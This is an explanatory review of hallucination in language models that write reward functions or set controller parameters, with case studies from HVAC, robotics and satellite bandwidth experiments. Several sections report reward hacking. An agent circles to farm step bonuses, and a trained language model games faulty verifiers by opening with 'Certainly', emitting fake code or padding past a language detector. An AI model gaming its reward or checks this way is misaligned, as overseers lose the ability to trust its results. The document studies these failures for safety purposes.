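# Hallucination in language models that design rewards or make decisions inside control loops, and the safeguards against it

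## Language models in control loops, and what hallucination means there

Large language models are programs that generate text and code in response to written instructions. They are best known as chatbots, but engineers have also begun to connect them to buildings, robots, vehicles and communication networks, where their output changes what a physical system does. Language models sometimes hallucinate, meaning they produce output that looks right but is wrong. A user has a chance to notice the error in a conversation, but an automated system may act on a wrong number, for example by moving a valve, before anyone notices.

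### The control loop

A heated room has all the parts of a control loop. Suppose the thermostat is set to 21 °C and a thermometer measures 19 °C. The thermostat subtracts the measurement from the target, finds that the room is two degrees too cold, and opens the radiator valve. The room warms, the thermometer sends the new temperature to the thermostat, and the cycle repeats. Control engineers call the thing under control the plant (here the room and its radiator), the device that computes the command the controller (here the thermostat), and the target value the setpoint. Feedback is the return of the measurement to the controller. Nosrati, Tepljakov and colleagues (2026), in *When control meets large language models*, trace the idea to the mathematician Norbert Wiener, who in 1948 identified feedback as the basic mechanism of self-regulating systems.

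Feedback compensates for many errors automatically. If the radiator is weaker than the designer expected, the valve stays open longer. But feedback doesn't correct errors in the target or the rule. If someone types 31 instead of 21, the loop will hold the room at 31 °C just as steadily. If the subtraction is reversed, a cold room registers as too warm and the valve closes. The room then cools further, and the growing difference keeps the valve shut.

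### Reinforcement learning

A thermostat follows a rule that an engineer wrote, whereas in reinforcement learning a program called the agent finds the rule by trial and error, usually in a simulator. *Tutorial on Large Language Model-Enhanced Reinforcement Learning for Wireless Networks* (Cai, Fu and colleagues, 2025) gives the standard formulation. At each step the agent observes a state (room temperatures, weather, time of day), picks an action (such as a new setpoint) and receives a reward, a number that scores the result. The policy is the rule that maps states to actions, now usually a neural network. Training searches for the policy with the highest expected return, which is the sum of future rewards with later ones shrunk by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1: r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … Future rewards are unknown when the agent picks an action, so many algorithms also learn a value estimate,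 the return to expect from a given state.

Proximal policy optimization, or PPO, is a widely used algorithm of this type. It trains two networks side by side. The actor is the policy; the critic supplies the value estimates, against which an action turns out better or worse than expected. PPO then makes the better actions more probable, but in small steps: once an action's probability has moved a set margin away from its old value, pushing it further earns no extra credit. Bhatt, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *ThermoLLM*, set that margin at 10% when they trained PPO to heat and cool a simulated office with five zones. Their reward function was

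R = −(ρ₁C₁ + ρ₂C₂ + ρ₃C₃ + ρ₄C₄ + ρ₅C₅ + E)

where C is the discomfort in each zone and E the power drawn by the heating and cooling equipment, both scaled to comparable ranges. The weight ρ is 1.1 for a zone with people in it and 0.1 for an empty one. The minus sign turns discomfort and power use into costs.

PPO trains the critic to predict the reward from such a formula and the actor to increase it, regardless of what the formula measures.

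### Where the language model sits

Cai and colleagues describe several roles for a language model in reinforcement learning. In two of them, reward designer and decision-maker, the model's output directly affects what the agent learns or does. How much harm a wrong output can do depends a good deal on when the model produces it.

A language model that designs rewards before deployment has the most time to respond. It writes the reward function offline, engineers train a policy on it, and only the policy runs on the plant, so a ten-minute wait for the model's answer is acceptable. In *Large Language Models in the Loop*, a survey of language models in control systems, Du and Chan (2026) count reward writing among the design-time uses, which keep the strongest guarantees because engineers can verify the product before use. Those guarantees cover only what the engineers verify, and a reward function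 can pass every software check and still teach the wrong behaviour.

The reward designer can also adjust the reward during operation. On a hot day with a full office, it might raise the comfort weights in the formula above while the agent goes on learning. Such a change has to be made within minutes, which leaves little time to retrain the agent and compare results. Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model (LLM)-enabled Reinforcement Learning for Wireless Network Optimization*, distinguish a model that writes reward code from one that acts as the reward itself and scores behaviour from context. In the second case, engineers have no fixed formula to inspect.

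A supervisor sets goals or parameters for a running controller, such as setpoints, limits or the controller's own tuning, without changing the reward. Between calls, a conventional controller runs on the supervisor's last valid setting. Du and Chan describe calls as seconds to minutes apart. In ThermoLLM the language model proposes a heating and a cooling setpoint for each of the five zones every 15 minutes. Software rejects any heating setpoint outside 12 to 23.25 °C and any cooling setpoint outside 23.25 to 30 °C, and substitutes a rule-based setting if the response fails.

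Finally, the language model can choose actions directly, with no lower controller to interpret them. Most such systems make decisions on a timescale of seconds. Du and Chan place RT-2, a robot-control model derived from a language model, in the sub-second range, where they find essentially no formal guarantees. Direct control can be hard to distinguish from supervision. For example, ThermoLLM's simulator treats the ten setpoints as the action, but a thermostat in each zone still has to reach them.

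Language models are too slow for the fastest control loops because they build an answer piece by piece, and each piece requires a pass through a very large network. A model in a remote data centre adds transmission time. Bhatt and colleagues measured about 4.1 seconds per request, which is under half a percent of a 15-minute interval. In the same time, a motor controller that updates every millisecond would complete about 4,000 cycles, and a car at motorway speed would travel more than 100 metres on a decision computed from its old position. Smaller models that run on the machine itself shorten the delay, but Du and Chan still rate millisecond control as infeasible. Neubauer, Hong and colleagues (2026) reach a similar conclusion in their review of heating, ventilation and air conditioning, *Large Language Models for HVAC Operations in Building Energy Systems*. They find that about two seconds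 per step is fast enough for sequencing chillers, which takes minutes, but too slow for sub-second loops.

Practical use is well behind what researchers have proposed. Neubauer and colleagues reviewed 66 studies and judged none currently ready for use. Fifteen of the studies concerned control, and 12 of those ran only in simulation. The two with real-building trials reported results from the same office, over roughly seven and a half weeks.

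### Four kinds of error

The survey *Loki's Dance of Illusions* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) defines hallucinations as plausible responses that are factually inaccurate or disconnected from their context. In a control loop, the context is the specific plant's sensors, units, sign conventions and current condition, so a setpoint that suits one building can be a hallucination in another. Du and Chan model the error mathematically as a disturbance acting on the loop. Sorting errors by content is more useful for tracing where an output went wrong.

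**Invented interface elements** are sensors, variables, devices or functions that do not exist. In *Sasha* (2023), a study of smart homes, one recurring failure was a plan to switch on a cleaning robot in a home without one. *HomeBench* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2025) used 100 virtual homes with at least 47 devices each, put the device list in the prompt, and included requests for devices or functions that the home lacked. The correct response was an error marker. On single requests of this kind, GPT-4o responded correctly 79% of the time, DeepSeek-V3 39% and the small Llama 3 8B less than 1%. Adding four worked examples to the prompt raised GPT-4o to 87% and Llama to only 2%. These models are old and the rates have surely changed since, but the failures are still instructive because a model could respond to a request for a missing device by switching on the wrong one. In reward code, this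 kind of error is often easier to catch because a program that reads a nonexistent sensor usually stops with an error message.

**Wrong values or signs** give no such warning. If a language model had written the office reward above but left out the minus sign, the code would still run, and PPO would train an agent to waste energy and make people uncomfortable. If the model had swapped the two weights instead, the agent would prioritize the empty rooms. Neubauer and colleagues use the phrase "executable but wrong" for a similar problem, in which a language model generates models of buildings that compile and run but contain incorrect schedules or geometry.

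**Wrong beliefs about the situation or task** sit further back. Every number may follow correctly from a false premise. Du and Chan give the case of a robot arm that carries out a confident but incorrect plan and collides with an obstacle. A heating supervisor that takes an occupied meeting room for an empty one makes the same sort of mistake: the low setpoint is the right answer to the wrong situation. ("Belief" is shorthand here for whatever the output presupposes.)

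**Inconsistency between calls** means materially different outputs for the same input. Bhatt and colleagues ran two language-model controllers five times each through the same simulated June week in Arizona, with the same underlying model and settings. ThermoLLM used 304.80 kWh on average, with a standard deviation of 0.27. DARLIN, which has the language model summarize retrieved research papers before each decision, averaged 335.04 kWh with a standard deviation of 35.61. Bhatt and colleagues attribute DARLIN's larger spread to the summaries, whose content changed from run to run. However, they measured energy use and not the outputs themselves, so part of the spread may be a small initial difference that the loop enlarged. One different setpoint changes the room, which alters the next prompt, and from then on the inputs are no longer identical.

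Inconsistent outputs are not necessarily wrong, since two different setpoints may both be acceptable. A model can also be consistent and wrong, for example if it drops the same minus sign every time.

### Why language models produce such outputs

Hallucination arises partly from pretraining, the stage at which a model learns the patterns of a huge body of text. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) shows that errors would arise even if that text contained none, because a model that cannot tell valid statements from invalid ones will generate some invalid ones. The proof treats the model as a classifier that counts a statement as valid if the model assigns it a probability above a certain threshold, and as an error otherwise. The paper proves that the model's rate of generating errors must be at least about twice the classifier's rate of mistakes on an even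 mix of true statements and random false ones. The bound includes two correction terms, which are small when wrong answers far outnumber right ones and the model's probabilities match real frequencies.

Hallucination is worst for arbitrary facts, which can't be inferred from a pattern. If a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear there exactly once, a pretrained model should get at least about a fifth of birthdays wrong. Control systems contain many such facts. Neubauer and colleagues describe the names of measuring points in buildings as cryptic and specific to each vendor, and a model can't work out from general knowledge what an installer called the return-air sensor on the third floor. The birthday result probably applies to these names too, though Kalai and colleagues did not test it on control systems.

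Listing the names in the prompt helps but does not prevent every error. The HomeBench models still made errors with the device list in their prompts. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds are in DEEPSEEK, it returned 2 or 3 in ten trials instead of 1, even though the word was in the question.

Later training could teach a model to admit ignorance, but Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests discourage this. Most tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". Of ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine gave no credit for abstaining. A guess with a 10% chance of being right is then worth 0.1 points on average and abstaining is worth zero, so a developer who tunes a model for high scores tunes it to guess. They asked one such model for Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew, and it gave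 three different wrong dates.

One proposed remedy for hallucination is to state a confidence threshold t and deduct t/(1−t) points for a wrong answer. With t at 0.9, a wrong answer loses nine points, so guessing raises the expected score only when the chance of being right exceeds 90%. This is much closer to the situation in a control loop, where a bad setpoint can do far more harm than keeping the old one for another 15 minutes.

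Training on human ratings can also contribute to hallucination. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) notes that developers train models on human judgments of their answers, and that people tend to prefer answers that agree with their own views. An operator who describes the plant wrongly may therefore get a plan that builds on the mistake.

*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (Mohsin, Umer and colleagues, 2025) proves that for any list of models that a computer could enumerate, there is a task on which every one of them fails at least once. Kalai and colleagues reply that a system which answers a fixed set of questions and otherwise says "I don't know" never hallucinates. The two claims are compatible because Mohsin and colleagues count any incorrect output as a hallucination and assume that every input has a correct answer, with no credit for declining. Kalai and colleagues'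 point is more useful for control, because a supervisor can decline to answer and leave the last valid setting in place. However, the plant keeps changing while the model abstains, so the old setting may become unsafe.

### Related faults, and how to read the rates

Reward hacking is a different failure, though it can start from the same bad formula. The term refers to an agent that collects a high reward without doing what the designer wanted. Imagine a reward that pays one point each time the room temperature enters the comfortable range. An agent can earn more by letting the room drift out and back all day than by keeping it comfortable. The agent has hallucinated nothing; it has optimized what it was given. If a language model wrote the reward, its wrong belief about the task came first and the hacking followed in training. If a person wrote it, there need be no hallucination anywhere.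 (Mohsin and colleagues use "reward hacking" for the training of language models themselves, where confident answers collect undeserved approval.)

A third possibility is that the task was badly described. An engineer who asks for 21 °C and forgets to mention that the office is empty at night will get a reward function that heats it at night. The output is faithful to the brief, so checking it against the brief will not reveal that the brief was wrong. HomeBench separates the user's errors from the model's. Asking for a device that does not exist is the user's mistake, and operating some other device in response is the model's.

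Many papers do not make these distinctions. Alongside their working definition, Li, Wang and colleagues give a formal one under which every response outside the set of correct answers is a hallucination. Because the formal definition compares wording and not meaning, a correct answer in an unexpected form would also count as a hallucination. A "hallucination rate" calculated this way is an error rate, and few or many of the errors may be inventions. The unit of counting matters just as much. On HomeBench requests that covered several devices and were invalid in every part, GPT-4o scored 0% when whole requests were counted and 55 out of 100 on a measure that credits each part.

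Fallback rates miss most of what could go wrong. ThermoLLM fell back on its rules in 0.07% of decisions, but only failed requests, malformed responses and setpoints outside the limits trigger the fallback, so a setpoint within the limits but for the wrong room would pass. DARLIN's fallback rate was also low, at 0.12%, although its energy use varied by a tenth from run to run in the same set of experiments.

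## Errors in reward functions that a language model writes

People find reward functions hard to write. *Eureka* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2023) cites a survey of reinforcement-learning researchers and practitioners in which 92% designed rewards by manual trial and error and 89% considered their own rewards suboptimal. A language model can take over much of this work, but its mistakes show up in behaviour only after a training run. Their effect on the policy depends heavily on the kind of mistake.

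### From a task description to a trained policy

Eureka, Text2Reward and Language to Rewards (L2R) established the method in 2023. Eureka has the most complete cycle. A language model (GPT-4 in the original experiments) receives a short description of the task, such as making a four-legged robot run forward as fast as possible. It also receives the environment interface, which lists the quantities a reward function can read, such as positions and joint speeds. In Eureka, the interface is an extract from the simulator's source code. The model returns a Python function that computes a reward from some of those quantities.

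Software then trains a policy on that function with PPO. Eureka checks whether the policy can do the task by using a separate fitness score that people wrote in advance. For opening a cabinet, the score is 1 if the door has moved past a fixed position and 0 otherwise. Finally, the software summarizes the training run by listing the fitness score and the value of each reward term at regular intervals. The model uses this summary to revise the best function so far.

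Eureka generates 16 reward functions per round for five rounds, and repeats this search five times for each task. Its rewards beat expert-written ones on 83% of 29 simulated robot tasks. When Ma and colleagues gave the model only the fitness score, without the term-by-term summary, the average result on one group of nine tasks fell by 28.6%.

*Text2Reward* (Xie, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) also lets the model write the whole reward function. It gives the model a compact description of the robot and the objects, written as Python classes. The software runs the new code and returns any error message to the model so that it can fix the code. After training, a person can watch videos of the policy and suggest changes in plain language. On 13 of 17 manipulation tasks, policies trained this way did about as well as those trained on expert rewards, or better.

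The model writes much less in L2R. Yu, Gileadi and colleagues (2023), in *Language to Rewards for Robotic Skill Synthesis*, had one language model describe the desired movement by filling in a template, and a second turn the description into calls to functions that engineers had already written. The reward always has the form

R = −(w₁n₁(r₁) + w₂n₂(r₂) + …)

where each r is the gap between a measured quantity and its target, such as body height minus desired body height. The function n turns the gap into a penalty that is smallest when the gap is zero, and w is a weight that cannot be negative. The model chooses the terms, the targets and the weights. It can therefore ask for the wrong height, but it can't pay the robot for missing the height it asked for.

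L2R also skips policy training. A planner uses the reward to plan a short sequence of actions, carries out the first part and plans again at the next control step. A user sees the result of a new reward almost immediately, but a bad reward affects the robot just as quickly. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that fixed terms make the system more stable but less flexible. For example, their design does not support a reward that changes over time.

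### Code that does not run

The simplest error is referring to a variable that the simulator does not have, which usually stops the program before training begins. Code also fails when it combines lists of different lengths or returns its result in the wrong format.

In *A Large Language Model-Driven Reward Design Framework via Dynamic Feedback*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2024) measured how often this happens. They compared the three earlier systems with their own, called CARD, on 12 simulated manipulation tasks. CARD has the model write a complete function, tests whether it runs, and then gives the model feedback from training for two rounds of revision.

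| System | What the language model writes | Functions that failed to execute |
|---|---|---|
| L2R | Values for ready-made functions | 6% |
| CARD | Whole function, then revisions | 12% |
| Eureka | Whole function, then revisions | 17% |
| Text2Reward | Whole function, one attempt | 48% |

Sun and colleagues attribute L2R's low rate to the small amount of code the model has to write, since it only sets coefficients and does not implement the functions. They often found undefined variables or departures from the required template in the failed Text2Reward code. Their explanation is plausible, but L2R also relied on more human work, because they built its ready-made functions from parts of the expert-written rewards for the same tasks.

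The other three rates are harder to compare. The Text2Reward figure comes from 16 independent first attempts per task, while the Eureka and CARD figures mix first attempts with revisions, many of which presumably started from code that already worked. Failure rates within each average also vary widely between tasks. Text2Reward failed 88% of the time on unlocking a door and 25% on opening a cabinet door. CARD had no failures on eight tasks but failed 57% of the time on opening a cabinet drawer, where even L2R failed 31% of the time.

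Xie and colleagues found far fewer errors in their own system. They read 200 functions and judged 10% faulty among the 100 written with a worked example in the prompt and 13% among the 100 written without one. The most common fault was using an attribute that belonged to a different class of object (4% with the example and 6% without). Invented attributes accounted for 2% and 3%. The two studies used different versions of GPT-4, and Xie and colleagues had no category for code that broke the template, but these differences may not explain the whole gap between their 13% and the other study's 48%.

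All these figures are for 2023 versions of GPT-4. Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, gave three recent models a prompt that documented every action and readable field, and found no invented fields or invalid action numbers in the finished reward functions. Complete documentation seems to remove most errors of this kind, at least in a small and tidy simulator.

### Code that runs but rewards the wrong behaviour

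Ma and colleagues ran L2R on the task of making a humanoid robot run as fast as possible. One of the rewards it wrote consisted of three valid calls, which set the torso height to 1.1, the speed to 3.6 and the angle to the target to zero. This reward scored 0.0 on a scale where 1 matches the expert reward and 0 matches training on the fitness score alone. It would still count as a success in a table of execution errors, because its calls were valid.

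**Misreading the interface** leads a model to attach the reward to the wrong event. In the grid world that Wang and colleagues used, the agent has seven actions, numbered from 0: turn left, turn right, move forward, pick up, drop, toggle and done. "Pick up" is therefore action 3, but a model that counts from 1 will write the bonus for action 4 and reward the agent for dropping the key. PPO trains on the reward values, not on the code comment that describes the bonus as a reward for picking up, so it will make dropping more frequent. The agent may learn to pick up the key only to drop it again.

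Some misreadings are hard to confirm even when the code is available. CARD's final reward for unlocking a door includes a bonus that Sun and colleagues describe as encouraging the gripper to close. The bonus is proportional to 1 − |x|, where x appears to be the gripper's openness. According to the prompt, openness runs from −1 to 1, so the bonus would be largest when the gripper is half open. Either the prompt gives the wrong range or the formula does not match its description. The policy's success rate still rose considerably, so the training result did not reveal the discrepancy.

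**A reversed sign** trains the policy to do what the term should discourage. Xie and colleagues published a reward function for teaching a four-legged robot to wave its right front leg. It adds 0.2 times the speed of that leg's joints and subtracts 0.1 times the speed of the joints in the other three legs. If the model had added the second term instead of subtracting it, the robot would earn reward for moving all four legs quickly, and longer training would reinforce that behavior.

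People can also introduce the mistake. For their test of L2R, Ma and colleagues gave the model one function that rewards a small distance between two objects and another that rewards a large distance. Their instructions described both as making the objects "get closer to each other". This was probably a copying error, and they report no effect from it. But a model that relied on the description could call the second function to bring a hand to a door handle, and the resulting policy would keep the hand as far away as possible.

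Comparing the code with an expert's reward does not reliably reveal a reversed sign, because two reward functions can disagree in most situations and still lead to the same skill. Ma and colleagues measured the correlation between Eureka's rewards and the human ones, and in a few cases it was negative even though the Eureka reward produced much better policies.

**A missing term** leaves part of the task unrewarded. Without the template step, L2R's second model often rewarded an open drawer but omitted a reward for moving the hand toward the handle. Such a reward correctly specifies the goal, but a robot that never touches the handle receives no signal about how to open the drawer.

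### A bonus that outweighs the goal

Scaling errors are the hardest to see in code because every term and sign can be correct. Designers often add small bonuses for progress, since an agent rewarded only at the goal may never find it. However, an agent can collect a small bonus many times.

Suppose that reaching the goal pays 1 and ends the episode, that every step before it pays 0.02, and that the discount factor is 0.99. An agent that takes 20 steps and then reaches the goal earns

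from the steps: 0.02 × (1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + … + 0.99¹⁹) = 0.02 × (1 − 0.99²⁰) / (1 − 0.99) ≈ 0.36

from the goal: 1 × 0.99²⁰ ≈ 0.82

for a total of about 1.18. An agent that never reaches the goal goes on collecting the bonus forever:

0.02 × (1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + …) = 0.02 / (1 − 0.99) = 2.0

The best policy under this reward is to avoid the goal. Even an agent right next to the goal does better by staying out, because entering gives a reward of 1 and ends a stream of bonuses worth 2.

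With a bonus of 0.02 per step, reaching the goal after n steps is worth 2 − 0.99ⁿ. This grows with every step of delay, from 1 for arriving at once to 1.18 after 20 steps and 1.63 after 100. Delay is rewarded whenever the bonus exceeds (1 − 0.99) × 1 = 0.01 per step, the level at which an endless stream of bonuses is worth exactly as much as the goal. With a bonus of 0.005, finishing after 20 steps is worth about 0.91 and never finishing only 0.5, so the agent does better by finishing sooner. A language model that writes 0.02 instead of 0.005 has therefore made an error, but it is easy to miss because the choice between the two values looks arbitrary.

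Most simulators stop an episode after a fixed number of steps. With a limit of 100 steps, wandering until the end yields 1.27, still more than finishing at step 20. Arriving on the last step yields 1.63, so the best policy is to reach the goal as late as possible, but a real agent may never discover that policy. Wang and colleagues trained agents with a discount of 0.99 to find a key, open a door and reach a goal, and one generated reward gave 0.02 for each forward move. The agent learned to walk in circles, accumulating a high reward while completing the task about 5% of the time. They point out that generated rewards lack the guarantee of potential-based shaping, a way of adding bonuses that leaves the best policy unchanged.

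Less extreme imbalances produce a policy that does most of the task. In one of Xie and colleagues' experiments, a robot arm had to stack one cube on another and let go. The first generated reward gave up to 3 points per step for holding the cube in the right place and 5 for a finished stack, but at most 1 if the robot let go before the cube was stable and in position. The robot stacked the cube but kept hold of it. The drop from 3 to 1 is a likely reason, since any clumsy release lowered the agent's reward before it could discover the 5 points for finishing. A person who watched the video told the model that the robot should release the cube, and after two rounds of such feedback the policy succeeded almost every time.

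### Why crashes do less harm

A reward function that crashes usually does so before there is a policy that could do any damage. The crash also produces an error message, so software can detect it without understanding the task. CARD discards a function that fails its execution test and asks for another, up to ten times. Eureka relies on generating many functions, and at least one of the first 16 ran in every environment that Ma and colleagues tried. If attempts fail independently 48% of the time, the chance that all 16 fail is about 8 in a million. Even at a failure rate of 88%, the chance is only about 13%.

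When a faulty reward function runs without crashing, finding the error takes at least one training run, which lasted from half an hour to about four hours per task in Sun and colleagues' experiments. The training curve may not reveal the error, because the reward rises as it would if everything were correct. The agent that walked in circles had a high reward, but Wang and colleagues detected the fault from the success rate, which they measured separately.

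Eureka's fitness score serves the same purpose, and it lets Eureka discard a reward with a reversed sign. But someone has to write the score, and Ma and colleagues concede that it may not match what people want, or may not exist for open-ended tasks. An engineer who already had a reliable measure of good behaviour for a new plant would have solved much of the reward-design problem. Without one, automatic filtering removes only the reward functions that crash, so faulty ones that run reach the plant.

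Some coding errors crash the program late or not at all. Python reports an undefined variable only when it reaches the line that uses it, so a mistake in the branch for a successful grasp can go unnoticed until the agent first grasps something. Code that substitutes zero for a missing sensor reading won't crash, but the reward term that uses the reading will have no effect.

Repairing a reward function that crashes can also introduce a silent error. Sun and colleagues warn that a model may change the function's logic to remove an error message, so CARD starts again instead. Text2Reward returns the message to the model, which reduced execution errors from about 10% to nearly zero. Some of the repaired functions may have lost part of their original purpose, which an execution test would not detect. Revising a reward that already works carries a similar risk. Sun and colleagues tried a third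 round of revision on nine tasks, and performance fell considerably on two of them.

### Random and systematic errors

A language model may write a different reward function each time, so chance plays a part in which error it makes. But the training run uses one saved copy of the function, so an error in that copy, such as a wrong sign, is present at every step.

Whether an error is consistent matters because reinforcement learning averages over many trials. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, though in training language models rather than in physical control. They trained two small models on sums with decimals, using a reinforcement-learning method related to PPO. A verifier, a program that checks answers, gave a reward of 1 for a correct result and 0 for a wrong one. The researchers then built different faults into the verifier and tracked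 how many answers were really correct.

Random faults in the verifier slowed training, but final performance was close to that reached with a perfect verifier. If the verifier accepts half of all wrong answers at random, a wrong answer earns 0.5 on average while a right answer still earns 1, so the model keeps learning to favor right answers.

A verifier that consistently rejected certain correct answers also did little lasting harm. In an extreme case, it rejected every answer in English, which at first meant almost every answer. One of the two models switched to Chinese and went on to learn arithmetic. The other got past the language detector by adding repetitive words.

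Consistently accepting certain wrong answers did much more harm. When the verifier rewarded any answer containing the word "Certainly", the model began its answers with that word and stopped improving before it had mastered the task. When the trigger word was "python", the model learned to write imitation program code followed by an arbitrary number, and its accuracy fell to nearly zero. Egashira and colleagues attribute the difference to the imitation code, which replaced correct reasoning, whereas the model could still reason correctly after opening with "Certainly".

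A verifier's overall error rate did not predict how much it harmed training. One faulty verifier accepted answers within a certain distance of the correct value, whether above or below it. Another accepted such answers on only one side, so it made fewer mistakes at the start, but training with it ended worse, especially for the larger model. The one-sided fault apparently pushed the model to always overestimate or always underestimate.

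These results come from models with 1.7 and 7 billion parameters, one kind of arithmetic problem and rewards that were either 0 or 1. The numbers can't be assumed to hold for a robot or a heating system, where rewards vary continuously and actions have consequences over many steps. The mechanism probably does carry over, since the agent that circled for a reward of 0.02 per step had also found a wrong behaviour that was rewarded every time. If so, failing to reward good behaviour is usually a smaller problem than consistently rewarding bad behaviour, and a low error rate on a sample of situations is weak evidence of what the policy will learn.

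Egashira and colleagues replaced the faulty verifier with a perfect one for some of the training steps. In the runs that had only stopped improving, using the perfect verifier on one step in ten recovered most of the lost performance. In the run that collapsed, one step in ten only slowed the decline, and preventing it required the perfect verifier on every second step.

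## Reward weights that change from one call to the next

A language model can keep a reward function's formula but change its weights while the agent is still learning, for example because demand on a network has changed. Training can then fail even if each set of weights would be reasonable by itself. This problem differs from that of a faulty reward function, which usually stays the same throughout a training run.

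### What a new weight does to the value estimate

PPO's critic predicts the sum of future rewards, so its predictions hold only for the weights that produced those rewards. Suppose the reward function for a communication satellite penalises outages with a weight of 0.005, and the outage measure averages 0.2 per step. With a discount factor of 0.99, a steady reward adds up to 100 times its value per step, so outages contribute −0.005 × 0.2 × 100 = −0.1 to the value estimate. If a language model raises the weight to 0.5, the same outages contribute −10, but the critic's estimate still reflects the old weight until it has learned from enough new experience.

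PPO scores each action against the critic's prediction, so just after the change nearly every action seems to fall short, by up to 10 points. An error that large can hide a difference of 0.3 between a good choice and a poor one. Many implementations subtract the average error across a batch, but this removes only the part common to all situations, and the error is larger where outages are frequent. When the weight drops back to 0.005, the error changes sign and nearly every action looks good.

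Making the critic learn faster also makes it more sensitive to random noise. *Stochastic Tracking of Drifting Affine Fixed Points* (2026) explains that small learning steps average out the noise but follow a change slowly, while larger steps follow both the change and the noise more closely.

*Regime-Conditional Stabilisation of LLM-Augmented Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Keddouri, Houhou and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which three agents were trained to cover three landmarks. A small language model, Qwen 2.5 3B, set five weights for an extra bonus before every episode. The agents succeeded 74.4% of the time without the bonus and 15.2% with it, although the bonus was only about 5% as large as the basic reward. Holding the weights fixed for long phases raised success to 84.1%, and smoothing them raised it to 86.7%, so the model's weights were useful once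 they were more stable.

PPO would avoid some of that damage because it discards old experience. Keddouri and colleagues used QMIX, which learns from a store of the last 5,000 episodes and therefore mixes rewards from many different sets of weights. The researchers also caused some of the variation deliberately by revising the model's instructions during training. Even with constantly changing weights, the agents' success rate on a foraging task rose from 0.1% unaided to 95.0%.

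### The satellite experiment

Li (2026), in *When Adaptive Rewards Hurt*, tested changing weights with PPO. A simulated satellite at an altitude of 600 km serves the ground through 19 radio beams, and the agent divides 500 MHz of bandwidth among them. The reward is

R = w₁ × data rate − w₂ × outages − w₃ × switching − w₄ × queue overflow + w₅ × fairness

Software watches for changes in the pattern of traffic and requests new weights when it detects one. Li compared four ways of setting them:

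- **Fixed weights** stay the same throughout.
- **Rules** choose one of four expert-written sets. Peak demand above 120 Mbps in a beam, for instance, selects the set for disasters.
- **A small neural network** turns five traffic measurements into five weights. Li trained it on 22,000 simulated samples.
- **A language model**, Qwen3-4B, reads the measurements as text and returns the weights as JSON. Li fine-tuned it on 1,980 examples.

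Each PPO run lasted 500,000 steps, and Li repeated it with three random seeds. The known traffic patterns were urban, maritime, disaster and mixed. The new patterns were bursts from many small devices, a handover near the pole, and an extreme contrast between busy and quiet cells. The table gives average data rates with their standard deviations.

| Source of the weights | Known traffic (Mbps) | Weight changes | New traffic (Mbps) | Weight changes |
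|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 330.7 ± 42.1 | 0 | not reported | not reported |
| Rules | 342.8 ± 38.5 | 4 | 305.8 ± 48.9 | not reported |
| Small network | 357.9 ± 47.2 | 5 | 325.2 ± 18.1 | 5–6 |
| Language model | 192.4 ± 71.8 | 7 | 45.3 ± 43.0 | 9–10 |

The first three methods are too close on known traffic to rank with three seeds. The language model is clearly behind, and one of its runs on new traffic collapsed to 0.3 Mbps. It was also the only method with outages, and its outage score was 0.31 on known traffic and 0.44 on new traffic.

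In the logs, the language model's outage weight jumped between about 0.005 and about 0.5, with a coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the mean) of 0.87. The small network's outage weight ranged from 0.94 to 1.57, with a coefficient of variation of 0.19.

Each of the language model's outputs was still a set of five weights in the expected format, so a check on form, such as schema-constrained generation, would accept 0.005 as readily as 0.5. Neither value looks absurd by itself, since a low outage weight might suit quiet maritime traffic. The problem becomes visible only when someone compares successive answers.

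### Negative weights in a formula that subtracts

Early runs failed because the language model supplied negative weights for outages, switching and queue overflow. The formula already subtracts these terms, so their weights need to be positive. With an outage weight of −0.5, the outage term becomes −(−0.5) × outages = +0.5 × outages, and PPO trains the agent to cause outages. Data rates fell below 50 Mbps, and Li found the error only after four rounds of experiments.

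Negative weights are correct in a formula that adds its penalties, so neither the output nor the formula looks wrong on its own. A rule that rejects negative weights would have stopped the error at the first call. Poor performance was a much weaker clue, because the language model's final result on new traffic, 45.3 Mbps, was about as bad as the results from the runs with reversed penalties.

### Is instability the cause?

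Li concludes that PPO needs nearly constant rewards and that changing the weights does harm no matter how good the weights are. The main evidence is a comparison on the new traffic patterns. Li first looked for promising weights by changing one at a time by 20% and training for 50,000 steps. Raising the switching weight added 157.1 Mbps in the polar handover and 130.0 Mbps in the busy-and-quiet pattern. For the bursts, raising the data-rate weight helped most, adding 35.2 Mbps.

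Li then trained a network to follow these promising weights as the traffic changed. It averaged 103.3 ± 96.8 Mbps over eight seeds, with a median of 76.3. A network whose reward weights barely changed reached 342.1 Mbps. Limiting changes to one per 1,000 steps, with gradual transitions, lowered the rate from 82.6 to 34.7 Mbps.

These results suggest that very frequent changes are harmful, but the language model changed its weights too rarely for that to explain its failure. The network that followed the promising weights changed them 1,260 times in 250,000 steps, or about every 198 steps. The language model changed its weights nine or ten times in 500,000 steps, an average of about 50,000 steps between changes. That is as long as one of Li's tests, in which PPO had time to respond to a new weight. The small network did well with five or six changes, so four more can hardly account for a fall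 from 325.2 to 45.3 Mbps.

The size of the changes is a more likely explanation. The language model's outage weight varied by a factor of about 100, while the small network's highest value was less than twice its lowest. In the example above, a hundredfold change in the weight changed the value of the same behaviour from −0.1 to −10. Changing the weight from 0.94 to 1.57 would change that value only from about −19 to −31.

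The language model may also have set the outage weight too low. The weight was usually 0.5 or less, about half the small network's minimum, and an agent penalized only lightly for outages has little reason to prevent them. Li argues against this explanation because limiting the small network's weights to between 0.01 and 2.0 did not help (245.2 ± 203.7 Mbps). But the network's outage weights were already within those limits, so the test did not show what happens when that weight is too low. Holding the outage weight at 0.005 in one run and at 0.5 in another would separate the effect of its level from the effect of its jumps.

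The comparison between 103.3 and 342.1 Mbps has the same weakness, because the two networks differed greatly in the weights themselves as well as in how often they changed them. For the polar handover, the promising switching weight was 0.96, while the nearly constant network used between 0.004 and 0.042. Li does not report a full run with 0.96 held constant. That weight may be a poor one over 500,000 steps, even if it looked good after 50,000.

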